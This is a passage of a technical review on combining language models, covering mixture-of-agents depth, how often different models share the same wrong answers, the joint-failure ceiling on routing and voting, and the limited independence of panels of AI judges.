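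Weak candidate answers can also worsen the output of an aggregator that would have done well alone. Wunderlich and colleagues replaced some of the 70-billion-parameter models in their largest system with an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family.

| Final aggregator | Small proposers | Large proposers |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Large | 52.9% | 71.4% |

Reading the small model's answers lowered the large model's score by 11.4 points, from 64.3% when it answered alone to 52.9% when it aggregated them. The 2024 aggregation prompt included a warning that some of the answers might be wrong, but this was evidently not enough to prevent the drop.

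Wunderlich and colleagues conclude that the proposers matter more than the aggregator. But in the four-layer system they tested, the proposers also did the reading and rewriting in the two middle layers, and they made 15 of the 16 calls. Replacing them therefore changed most of the aggregation as well as the first drafts. For this reason, the conclusion may not conflict with the OpenRouter and TrustedRouter results, where changing the final writer made a large difference.

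### Why added layers stop helping

Ping, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *ReM-MoA*, tested mixture-of-agents with one to nine layers of proposers, followed by a final aggregator. The proposers were three different models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Standard mixture-of-agents scored highest with three proposer layers on four of the five tests. On the fifth, a re-checked version of MMLU called MMLU-redux, every added layer lowered accuracy. With nine layers, the standard system made 28 calls per question and scored lower on all five tests than it did with one layer, which took four calls.

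Wunderlich and colleagues found gains up to four layers, but they counted the final aggregator as a layer, so their deepest winning system was no deeper than the one that performed best for Ping and colleagues. The two studies' results differ more on the balance between proposers and layers. Under the Göttingen rule, a system with three proposers should have only one proposer layer before the aggregator, whereas Ping and colleagues usually got the best results from three proposer layers.

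They give three reasons for the decline. Each layer passes on its mistakes along with its good reasoning, so errors can build up. A good solution from an early layer is lost if the next layer leaves it out. Because all the models in a layer read the same text, their answers become more alike. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) reach a similar conclusion in a theoretical model, where limited context windows, information lost between agents and shared failures can make a multi-agent system's performance level off or collapse.

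ReM-MoA addresses these problems by storing all earlier solutions in a memory. After each layer, a reviewer model compares the new solutions, scores them and writes a reason for each score. The proposers in the next layer receive different selections from the memory. One gets the best and the worst solution so far, another gets the two best, and the third gets the two worst as examples of what to avoid. The table compares the two designs.

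| Proposer layers | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, standard | 65.0% | 70.0% | 67.8% | 61.0% |
| MATH, ReM-MoA | 68.0% | 75.0% | 78.5% | 81.0% |
| MMLU-redux, standard | 61.5% | 58.2% | 55.8% | 52.4% |
| MMLU-redux, ReM-MoA | 64.0% | 67.0% | 68.3% | 68.9% |

Ping and colleagues removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered. With nine layers, letting the proposers see only the previous layer's solutions lowered average accuracy by 4.3 points. Giving all three proposers the same selection lowered it by 2.5, and removing the reviewer's reasons lowered it by 1.5. Keeping good early solutions available therefore mattered most, but giving the proposers different material also helped.

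The reviewer adds one call per layer, so ReM-MoA makes 37 calls with nine layers. When both designs make 13 calls, ReM-MoA still scores higher, averaging 68.9% over the five tests with three proposer layers, compared with 61.9% for the standard design with four. But Ping and colleagues compared ReM-MoA only with other forms of mixture-of-agents, so whether it beats a vote among the same number of samples is unknown.

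## How often pairs of models make the same mistake

When one model gives a wrong answer, a second model is most useful if it gives a different answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. They used answers from 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and from 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard that includes commercial models. They also had 20 models rate job applicants. When two models on HELM were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

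### Agreement on wrong answers

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same option.

A HELM question has four options, three of them wrong. If two models each pick a wrong option at random, they pick the same one a third of the time, so the chance level is one third. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which gives a chance level of one ninth. Some have fewer, which raises the average chance level to 12.7%.

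| Leaderboard | Questions | Chance level | Average agreement when both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |

One HELM question asks how a court would probably rule on a law that makes new candidates collect five times as many signatures as experienced ones. No model chose D, the answer listed as correct. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* shows answers from six models, five of which chose B and one of which chose A. Of the 15 possible pairs of these models, 10 (67%) gave the same wrong answer.

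Models that err independently can still match more often than random choice would predict if some wrong answers are more popular than others. Suppose 70% of the models that err choose one wrong option, 20% choose another and 10% choose the third. Two models choosing independently would then give the same answer on 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 54% of the questions they both get wrong. An average of 60% therefore doesn't show that the models learned their mistakes from a common source. But matching wrong answers are just as misleading, whatever their cause, to anyone who takes agreement as a sign of correctness.

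All the Hugging Face pairs and 97.5% of the HELM pairs matched more often than chance. Two of Meta's Llama models reached 97%, which is unsurprising because one adds vision to the other's model family. The most extreme pair that Kim and colleagues describe came from different companies: Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3. They were both wrong on about 22% of all questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, differing on about four in 3,000. They also had the same accuracy, 77.99%. Such a close match would make sense if both ran on the same underlying model, but Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them.

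For the hiring task, models scored how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and people rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations. Kim and colleagues subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and measured how strongly these differences correlated between models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. This figure is harder to interpret, because any quirk in the human rating appears in both models' errors. If the human and the two models all had independent errors of the same size, the correlation would still be 0.5. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but this figure has the same problem, because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

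Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that all pairs among 37 models gave the same wrong answers on MMLU-Pro more often than chance would predict. Newer models also share errors. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) tested three models on questions about images and found that pairs chose the same wrong option on 64% to 74% of the questions both models got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), this rate averaged 87% across 15 models, and a majority vote among them scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

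### What predicts a shared mistake

Kim and colleagues used a regression to find which pairs matched most often. The baseline is a pair of models with average accuracy and different developers. The other rows give the change from that baseline, in percentage points for the leaderboards and in correlation for the résumés.

| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.8% | 60.2% | 0.65 |
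| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | – | – |
| One model is one standard deviation more accurate | +1.3 to +1.4 | +5.4 to +5.5 | +0.02 to +0.03 |
| Further increase if both are | +2.3 | +2.6 | +0.04 |

On HELM, when two models from different companies are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, they should give the same wrong answer on 74% of the questions they both get wrong. If both were one standard deviation less accurate than average, the rate would be 52% for models from different companies and 54% for models from the same company. So choosing models from different companies does little to prevent shared mistakes if both models are strong.

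Having the same company and architecture mattered more on Hugging Face, probably because many models there are fine-tuned versions of the same few base models. Sharing both added 14 points, while the same increase in both models' accuracy added about five. Models of similar size also made the same mistake more often.

The regression explains 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM. Its tiny standard errors are probably too small, because the 60,726 Hugging Face pairs come from only 349 models and each model appears in hundreds of pairs.

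Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They calculated how often two models would agree if each kept its actual accuracy but answered independently of the other, then measured how far the actual agreement exceeded this. They compared each of 130 models only with similarly accurate models from other developers, and found that the excess was larger for more accurate models. Their calculation also assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, so if two models chose the same wrong option because it was especially attractive, their agreement would still count as similarity.

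### Possible causes

Some shared mistakes clearly come from wrong answer keys and tempting wrong options. The evidence is much weaker on how many of the rest come from each of three other causes: overlapping training data, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and similar post-training.

If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are scored as making the same mistake. This inflates agreement more for accurate models, because faulty keys account for a larger share of their scored errors. Suppose the key is wrong on 2% of questions, both models answer those questions correctly, and they give the same wrong answer on half of the questions they both really get wrong. If two weak models are scored as both wrong on 40% of questions, the faulty keys raise their agreement from 50% to 52.5%. If two strong models are scored as both wrong on 8%, the faulty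 keys account for a quarter of those questions and raise agreement from 50% to 62.5%.

Bradley found seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same option marked wrong. In six of them, either the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. Bradley considers such cases exceptional, but *From Small to Large* (2026) suggests they remain common among the questions that strong models miss together. It examined 94 medical questions that all twelve tested models missed and on which at least eight chose the same answer. An audit rejected the published key for 59 of them. However, Claude Opus 5.5 did the initial check, and an AI auditor could make the same mistake it is meant to detect. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that benchmark makers copy old labels into new benchmarks, so faulty keys can also affect several tests.

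Models with quite different training can choose the same tempting wrong option. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 189 models on 31,554 multiple-choice questions and estimated how likely models of different ability are to choose each option. Rankings based only on the wrong options each model chose had a correlation of 0.94 with rankings based on all its answers. Certain mistakes are therefore typical of certain levels of ability, and two equally capable models will tend to make the same ones. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) found a moderate correlation between the wrong options that models favour and those that students choose. This suggests that the questions themselves are partly responsible for these mistakes, although models have presumably also been trained on plenty of text containing the students' misconceptions.

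A preference for a particular answer letter could produce matches too. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the small model Llama-3.2-1B answered "A" in 81% of its replies. Shuffling each model's answers among questions keeps its letter preferences but breaks the link to the question, so it shows how much agreement those preferences produce. In the image tests, shuffling reduced agreement on wrong answers to 26–27%, far below the actual rate. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a similar drop, from 67% to 31%, for GPT-4.1 and a Claude Haiku model, based on only 15 shared errors. Letter preferences therefore explain little of the agreement in these tests. Shuffling can't separate the other causes from one another, since they all depend on the question.

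Overlapping training data could plausibly explain much of the remainder, but none of these studies varied the training data while keeping everything else the same. Kim and colleagues' architecture effect doesn't separate the influence of architecture from that of training data, because models with the same base architecture often share both. Ali found hints that near-duplicate models, such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, fail on the same questions, but didn't test why.

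Distillation can pass errors from one model to another, as an experiment in *ErrOPD* (2026) showed. Researchers trained a teacher model to cut lists short after the seventh item, which it did in 48% of samples. A student that learned from this teacher through one training method did the same in about 25%. The experiment doesn't show how many of the shared mistakes on public leaderboards came from distillation. Goel and colleagues compared models from different developers partly to avoid shared mistakes from distillation, though a developer may also train on a competitor's outputs.

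The evidence on post-training is less direct. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similarity was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that repeated responses from one model were already close paraphrases of each other after the model was trained on example answers, before any training on preferences. That training may have caused the similarity or revealed a tendency already present in the base model. Responses can also be similar without containing the same errors.

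### Error rates and correlation

Two models can often agree when both are wrong and still share few mistakes, if they are rarely wrong together. Kim and colleagues' pairs chose the same answer more often on HELM than on Hugging Face when both models were wrong. But they gave the same wrong answer on only 9.2% of all HELM questions, compared with 17.7% on Hugging Face, where the models were wrong more often. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites these figures and offers a formula that separates how often models are wrong from how often their wrong answers match.

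They had pairs of models judge whether claims were true. If the models accept a share $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the false claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is what independent errors would produce, and the second is what correlation adds. In the earlier example of voters with shared failures, each was wrong 24% of the time and the correlation was about 0.17, so both were wrong on 5.76% + 3.04% = 8.8% of questions. Halving the correlation would lower this to about 7.3%. Cutting each voter's error rate from 24% to 18%, with the correlation still at about 0.17, would lower it more, to 5.7%.

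Gorbett and colleagues applied the formula to 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, including recent Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models. They compared the models' yes-or-no answers with linear probes, simple classifiers used to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the answers so that the models accepted as many claims as the probes did.

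| | False claims that both accept | Expected from independent errors | Added by correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models' answers | 13.3% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Probes | 9.1% | 5.4% | 3.7% |

The probes shared fewer mistakes than the answers did, almost entirely because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the answers' errors (0.28 compared with 0.25).

Pairing models from different families instead of the same family did little to reduce shared mistakes. With one type of probe, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so measuring a particular pair is far more informative than knowing whether its models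 come from the same family.

Measuring how often two models make the same mistake normally requires knowing which claims are true. Gorbett and colleagues found a minimum without this knowledge by giving both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and if both models do this, they are wrong about the same one.

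Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs of claims and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of those, they also accept the true one. The test shows a shared error rate of at least 6%, while the actual rate is 10%. It misses the other four because both models accepted only the false claim, which looks the same as agreeing on the truth. For the models' adjusted answers, the test caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset.

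### Effects on AI judges and hiring

Shared mistakes distort test scores when one model's answers are used as the answer key for another. Suppose the model supplying the key is right on 80% of questions and a weaker model is right on 60%. Both are right on 55% of questions and both are wrong on 15%. They give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, which is 9% of all questions. The weaker model therefore scores 64% (55% plus 9%), four points too high. If they never gave the same wrong answer, it would score 55%, five points too low.

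Kim and colleagues found that judges on both leaderboards overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or with the same architecture, and underrated more accurate ones. A judge that relies on its own answers can't give a model credit for correctly answering questions the judge gets wrong.

Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when judges evaluated written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time, although Llama was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. Across nine judges, models that made mistakes similar to the judge's received higher scores even after allowing for accuracy. Adding more judges may not remove these biases, because the additional judges may share them.

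Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When the firms ranked applicants with a variety of language models, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been poor candidates for every firm, so not all of the difference is necessarily unfair.

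In a second simulation, each firm could hire one person and applicants could choose between offers. When all the firms used the same language model, they were least successful at hiring the applicants whom people had rated highest. They were most successful with the latest model from each AI company. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of a random selection, but the gain in accuracy again outweighed the loss of diversity. Applicants who were hired got jobs they had ranked higher when every firm used the same model, because the favoured candidates could choose among several offers.

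## Sixty-seven models and the questions that all of them miss

Kim and colleagues compared models in pairs, which shows how often a second model repeats the first one's mistake. For a larger pool, the rate at which every model fails on the same question matters most. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen measured this joint failure rate, β, for 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open models. All 67 gave wrong answers to 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

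### The limit on selection

No selection method can have an accuracy above 1 − β, whether it picks an answer by vote, by ranking or by routing (sending each question to one model). The proof takes two lines:

1. On a share β of the questions every candidate is wrong, so the method returns a wrong answer whichever one it picks.
2. It can therefore be right on at most the remaining 1 − β, which a perfect selector would achieve.

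If the best single model has accuracy $a$, the greatest possible gain over that model is

$$(1-\beta) - a = (1-a) - \beta,$$

the best model's error rate minus β. A selector can improve on the best model only where that model is wrong and another is right. Chen credits the limit itself to older work on combining classifiers.

The MATH-500 results divide the questions into three groups.

| Result | Questions | Share |
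|---|---|---|
| Best model right | 276 | 83.6% |
| Best model wrong, at least one other right | 37 | 11.2% |
| All 67 models wrong | 17 | 5.2% |

The oracle accuracy is 94.8%, at most 11.2 points above the best model. Just to match that model, a real selector must pick a right answer on 276 of the 313 questions that at least one model answered correctly, or 88%.

These limits apply to this pool of models, not to the benchmark. Adding a model can lower β but never raise it, and a model that got 97% of these questions right would keep β at or below 3%. Chen left out variants built for long reasoning because their long outputs complicate automatic marking, but some of them would probably have solved a few of the 17 questions.

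### Answers that no model gave

The title of Chen's paper applies the ceiling to mixture-of-agents, but the proof covers only methods that return one of the candidates' answers. Synthesis can produce a new answer, which may be right even when every candidate is wrong, as in the gem problem. Chen also applies the ceiling to debate, although a debating model can change its answer to one that no model had given.

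In practice, synthesis rarely exceeds the limit by much. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), on about 1% of questions, a model that read several attempts wrote a correct answer even though all the attempts were wrong. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) tested two ways of merging three candidate answers to research tasks. Of 933 grading criteria that no candidate had met, the merged answers met 2.3% with one method and 2.4% with the other. But when exactly one candidate had met a criterion, the merged answer met it only 51.1% or 43.7% of the time, depending on the method.

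*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) had two 4-billion-parameter models aggregate their own answers over several rounds. Their accuracy never exceeded the share of problems that at least one of the first four samples had solved. The paper concludes that the models can't build correct solutions from incorrect ones. The accuracy figures don't support a conclusion that strong, because a model could solve a few problems that all four samples missed and fail on a larger number that at least one sample had solved.

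Farmanfarmaian's small model still solved 15.5% of problems after reading four wrong candidates. But four samples from one model can all be wrong through bad luck, even on a problem the model sometimes solves. A question that 67 different models all miss is likely to be much harder to solve this way.

### Why pairwise correlation can't determine β

Measuring β directly requires running the whole pool on the same questions. Chen proves that β cannot be calculated from the error correlations between pairs when a pool has three or more models. The table shows the counterexample, in which two pools of three models, A, B and C, each answer four questions.

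| Question | Models wrong in the first pool | Models wrong in the second pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both pools, each model is wrong on two of the four questions, and any two models are wrong together on exactly one, so the error correlation is zero for every pair, as it would be if the models were independent. Yet β is 0% in the first pool and 25% in the second. Three fully independent models with the same accuracy would have a β of 12.5%.

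The example also shows that a low β doesn't make majority voting accurate. The first pool is better for a perfect selector, but if the questions have two options, a majority vote gets only one of the four questions right, because two models outvote the correct one on the other three. In the second pool, the vote gets three of the four right.

### More joint failures than the correlations predict

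To predict β from correlations, we have to assume something about how larger groups of models fail. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, used a standard assumption called a Gaussian copula. In its simplest form, model $i$ has a hidden score on each question,

$$S_i = m + \sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_i,$$

and answers correctly when the score is above zero. $U$ represents how easy the question is for all the models, and $\xi_i$ is the model's own luck on that question. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The constant $m$ sets the overall accuracy, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two models' scores.

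Chen fitted this model and two more flexible versions to the MATH-500 results.

| Fitted model | Predicted β |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, one average correlation | 2.1% |
| Gaussian, a separate correlation for each pair | 2.3% |
| Clayton copula, which makes extreme joint failures more likely | 2.6% |
| Observed | 5.2% |

The observed rate was about 2.5 times what the simplest model predicted (90% confidence interval 1.7 to 3.4). The other two models predicted about half the observed rate.

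Chen's explanation is that some questions are impossible for every model, as in the nine-voter example. The Gaussian model assumes that each model has some chance of answering any question correctly, so the predicted β falls towards zero as the pool grows. But if 5% of questions are impossible for every model, the true β can never fall below 5%. The gap should therefore widen as the pool grows. When Chen drew random subsets of the 67 models, the ratio of observed to predicted failures rose from 1.0 for pairs to 2.5 for the full pool.

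An earlier version of the analysis put the excess at 32 times, which Chen traced to the wrong kind of correlation. The copula takes the correlation between the hidden scores, called the tetrachoric correlation, which was 0.78. The earlier version used the correlation between the right-or-wrong marks, which was 0.53. Marks correlate less strongly than scores because they don't record how close a model came. For two models that are each wrong half the time, for example, a score correlation of 0.78 gives a mark correlation of 0.57. Using 0.53 made joint failure look far less likely, with a predicted β of 0.16%.

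The corrected ratio is still uncertain because it depends on only 17 questions. On a harder set of mathematics problems, all 67 models missed 13 of 298, and the ratio was 8.3. Joint failure was slightly less common there (β was 4.4%), but the ratio was higher, mainly because the measured correlation was lower, which reduced the prediction. With the MATH-500 correlation, the ratio would have been 3.3. In another test, all 18 models failed on five of 63 difficult programming problems, 3.1 times the prediction, with an interval of 1.5 to 6.2.

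### Estimating β from a graded sample

The direct way to estimate β is to give every model the same sample of questions with known answers. The estimate is $K/n$, where $n$ is the number of questions and $K$ is the number that every model misses. The questions should come from the work the system will do, because β can differ greatly between tasks.

Chen uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes directly from the binomial distribution and works even when $K$ is small. The lower end of a 95% interval is the value of β that solves

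$$\sum_{j=K}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\beta^j(1-\beta)^{n-j} = 0.025.$$

The lower end is the value at which there is a 2.5% chance of seeing $K$ or more joint failures, and the upper end is the value at which there is a 2.5% chance of seeing $K$ or fewer.

For 17 failures in 330 questions, the interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, so the limit on selection could be anywhere from 91.9% to 97.0%. If we treat the best model's score as exact, the greatest possible gain is between 8.3 and 13.4 points. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many questions.

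Zero failures don't prove that β is zero. With $K = 0$, the upper end of the interval is

$$1 - 0.025^{1/n},$$

which is 2.8% for 130 questions.

The lower end of the interval for β helps a company decide whether a router is worth building. Suppose its best model gets 96% of its questions right, and all its models miss the same 12 questions in a sample of 500. The estimate of β is 2.4%, and the lower end of the interval is about 1.2%, so no selection method is likely to gain more than 4.0 − 1.2 = 2.8 points. If the company needs a gain of three points to cover the extra cost, it can drop the idea. Chen says this test costs nothing, but that is true only if the company already has the graded answers.

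Grading errors matter more for β than for ordinary accuracy, because joint failures are rare. For example, if the answer key were wrong on five of the 17 MATH-500 questions, the true β could be 3.6% instead of 5.2%. Chen kept only the programming problems for which the grader accepted a known correct solution, which should prevent most such errors. Checking the 17 mathematics questions by hand would take little work and give similar protection.

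Automatic graders can also miss correct answers. Chen's first grader got one model's accuracy wrong by 26 points, so Chen regraded all the answers with a better grader. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, found similar problems when they tested four Gemma 4 models. An AI judge's marks implied that none of the four could fully answer 17.0% of 51,689 questions. But the study's length limit had cut off 65% of the MMLU answers. The judge gave full marks to only 58.3% of the largest model's MMLU answers, although the model chose the correct letter in 82.1% of the answers with a readable choice. The judge marked the same model too generously on medical questions. A grading error can therefore make β look too high or too low.

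### The same questions without the options

Joint failure almost disappeared on multiple-choice questions. Among 130 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, Chen found none that all 52 models missed. The best model scored 84.6%, so a perfect selector would have gained 15.4 points.

To find out whether the subject or the format was responsible, Chen removed the options and had 18 models answer in their own words. Five AI judges compared each answer with the reference answer and decided by majority, with no judge voting on its own model's answers. All 18 models failed ten of the 79 questions with complete results, a β of 12.7%. β was close to zero on the multiple-choice version of the same questions. Among the 11 models that took both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% with options to 51% without them, and the best model's score fell from 91% to 77%.

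The size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% interval for β runs from 6.2% to 22.0%, and the choice of rule for combining the judges' decisions changes the estimate by a similar amount.

| Free-response answer counts as right if | Questions that all 18 models missed | β |
|---|---|---|
| Any judge accepts it | 3 | 3.8% |
| A majority accept it | 10 | 12.7% |
| All the judges accept it | 19 | 24.1% |

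Every rule gave some joint failures, so the direction of the result looks sound. However, the test changed both the format and the grading method, since a program marked the multiple-choice answers. It also left out 51 of the 130 questions because at least one model had no usable answer to each of them. Those questions were harder, so Chen expects that including them would raise β.

Guessing probably explains much of the difference. If 18 models guess independently among four options, the chance that all of them miss is 0.75¹⁸, or about 0.6%. With 52 models, it's about three in ten million. Real models tend to choose the same wrong options, so these figures are too low, but a large pool is still likely to include a lucky guess. That guess counts towards oracle accuracy even if nothing in the answer would help a selector identify it as right. Lucky guesses may therefore account for part of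 the 15.4-point gap on GPQA, all of which Chen treats as disagreement that a router could in principle resolve.

### What routers captured

A router uses only the question to predict which model will answer it correctly. Chen tested four routers on a smaller pool of 15 models and a mix of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. The best model scored 92.3% and a perfect selector would have scored 96.7%, so a router could have gained at most 4.4 points.

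| Router | Share of the possible gain captured |
|---|---|
| Simple classifier using the question's words and subject | 9% |
| More powerful predictor of each model's success | −9% |
| Classifier that names the best model directly | −127% |
| GPT-5-mini, given a description of each model's strengths | 0% |

A negative share means the router did worse than always using the best model. GPT-5-mini's share was exactly zero because it sent every question to that model. The simple classifier's share was 9%, with an interval from −67% to 50%, so its true effect could be a substantial gain or loss. The set had only 480 questions, too few to train a good router.

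More data doesn't seem to help much, though. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. Even the best were 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect selector, and the top five methods differed by an average of only 0.22 points. Increasing the training set to about 300,000 questions and using larger, better-trained networks to process them raised accuracy by an average of 1.24 points.

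Lu and colleagues found that routers mostly learn which models are good overall. That works when most models can answer the question. When only a few can, the router has to predict that a usually weaker model will succeed on this question, which is rarely possible from the question's wording. On their own benchmark of nine models, routers trailed a perfect selector by an average of 7.3 points on easy questions and 66.4 on hard ones. The researchers suggest giving routers the beginnings of the models' answers.

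Part of the gap may be impossible for any router to close. Suppose ten models each have an independent 10% chance of answering a question correctly. At least one will be right 65% of the time, but a router that commits to one model in advance will be right only 10% of the time. Teng-Ruei Chen (2026) estimated this effect in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, using 11 open models that answered every question 30 times. Such luck added 3.5 points to oracle accuracy on MATH-500 and 5.1 on GPQA-Diamond.

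It doesn't explain most of the gap that Lu and colleagues found. When they judged each model by the majority of ten answers instead of one, a perfect selector's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, which left about 93% of the gap. Better routers may therefore still be possible. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) points out that a failed router shows only the limits of the methods and information tried so far.

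### Votes with unequal members

A majority vote uses more information than a router because it includes the models' answers, but it doesn't account for which models are usually right. Chen formed all 455 groups of three from the 15 models and compared each group's majority vote with its best member. On average, the vote scored 2 points lower than the best member on the mixed questions and 10 points lower on MMLU-Pro.

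A vote can lose in this way even when errors are independent. Suppose three models answer two-option questions, and one is right 90% of the time while the other two are each right 70% of the time. The weaker models correct the strong one when it is wrong and they are both right, which happens on 0.10 × 0.70² = 4.9% of questions. They outvote it when it is right and they are both wrong, which happens on 0.90 × 0.30² = 8.1%. The vote therefore scores 86.8%, 3.2 points below the strong model alone. It would break even if each weaker model were right 75% of the time.

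The 15-model vote on Colombian law also scored lower than its best model, although *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A selector that picked a correct answer whenever any model gave one would have beaten the best model by 7.9 points.

### Mixing models of similar accuracy

If weak members are the problem, a mix of similarly accurate models should do better. Chen tested this with six models that scored between 74% and 86.5%, comparing three answers from different models with three samples from the best model alone. The error correlation was 0.42 between the different models and 0.80 between the repeated samples.

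The mixed panel won by an average of 2.7 points. Chen repeated the comparison with 60 different divisions of the saved samples, and the mixed panel won every time, by 1.0 to 5.0 points, so the result didn't depend on one lucky division. But all 60 comparisons used the same models and questions, so they don't show that the result would hold for other models or questions. On MATH-500, where the different models' errors were more correlated (0.59), the mixed panel's 2.0-point lead was not statistically significant.

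The result supports mixing models that are much closer in strength than those in the Self-MoA experiments. Models with "similar" accuracy still differed by up to 12.5 points, so the panel gained enough from variety to offset some weaker members. However, Chen's analysis treats combining as a form of voting, and an aggregator that reads and rewrites the answers might benefit more or less from the same variety.

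Chen also compared up to 502 groups of similarly accurate models. Groups with less correlated errors tended to gain more from voting, as the theory predicts, but the trend was not statistically significant after accounting for the groups being drawn from only nine models.

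## Nine AI judges that carry the information of about two votes

People often have several AI judges vote to guard against the mistakes of any one judge. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine judges from seven model families, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges made the same mistakes so often that, by a standard formula, their nine votes carried as much information as 2.18 independent votes.

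### The labelling task

The judges did natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In one item, the first sentence describes a woman in a tan top and jeans sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the second is "A woman is listening to music." The judge has to reply with one word: "entailment" if the second sentence must be true, "contradiction" if it must be false, or "neutral" if it could be either. Of 100 people who labelled this item, 93 chose neutral and 7 chose entailment. The majority's choice counts as correct.

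The items come from ChaosNLI, which Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of its three parts. MNLI and SNLI use the three labels above. Each AlphaNLI item contains the start and end of a short story, and the task is to choose which of two events better explains how the start led to the end.

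### From correlation to effective votes

Kohli marked each judge right or wrong on every MNLI item and calculated the error correlation for all 36 pairs of judges. The correlations ranged from 0.161 to 0.603, with a mean of 0.391.

To turn this into a number of votes, suppose that each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and that every pair of judges has correlation $\rho$. The average error of $k$ judges then has variance

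$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left[k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1+(k-1)\rho\right].$$

The average of $n$ independent errors has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18.$$

The 95% interval runs from 2.07 to 2.31. As $k$ grows, the formula approaches $1/\rho$, or about 2.6, so even a hundred more judges with the same average correlation would add less than half a vote. Panels of five of these judges already averaged 1.96 effective votes.

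The derivation assumes that all the judges have similar error rates and all the pairs have similar correlations. The error rates were fairly close, from 28% to 36%, but the correlations varied widely. Kohli therefore also divided the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation table, a measure of how strongly the judges' errors are correlated overall. This eigenvalue would be 1 for nine independent judges and 9 for nine identical ones. It was 4.17, which gives 9/4.17 = 2.16 effective votes, almost the same result.

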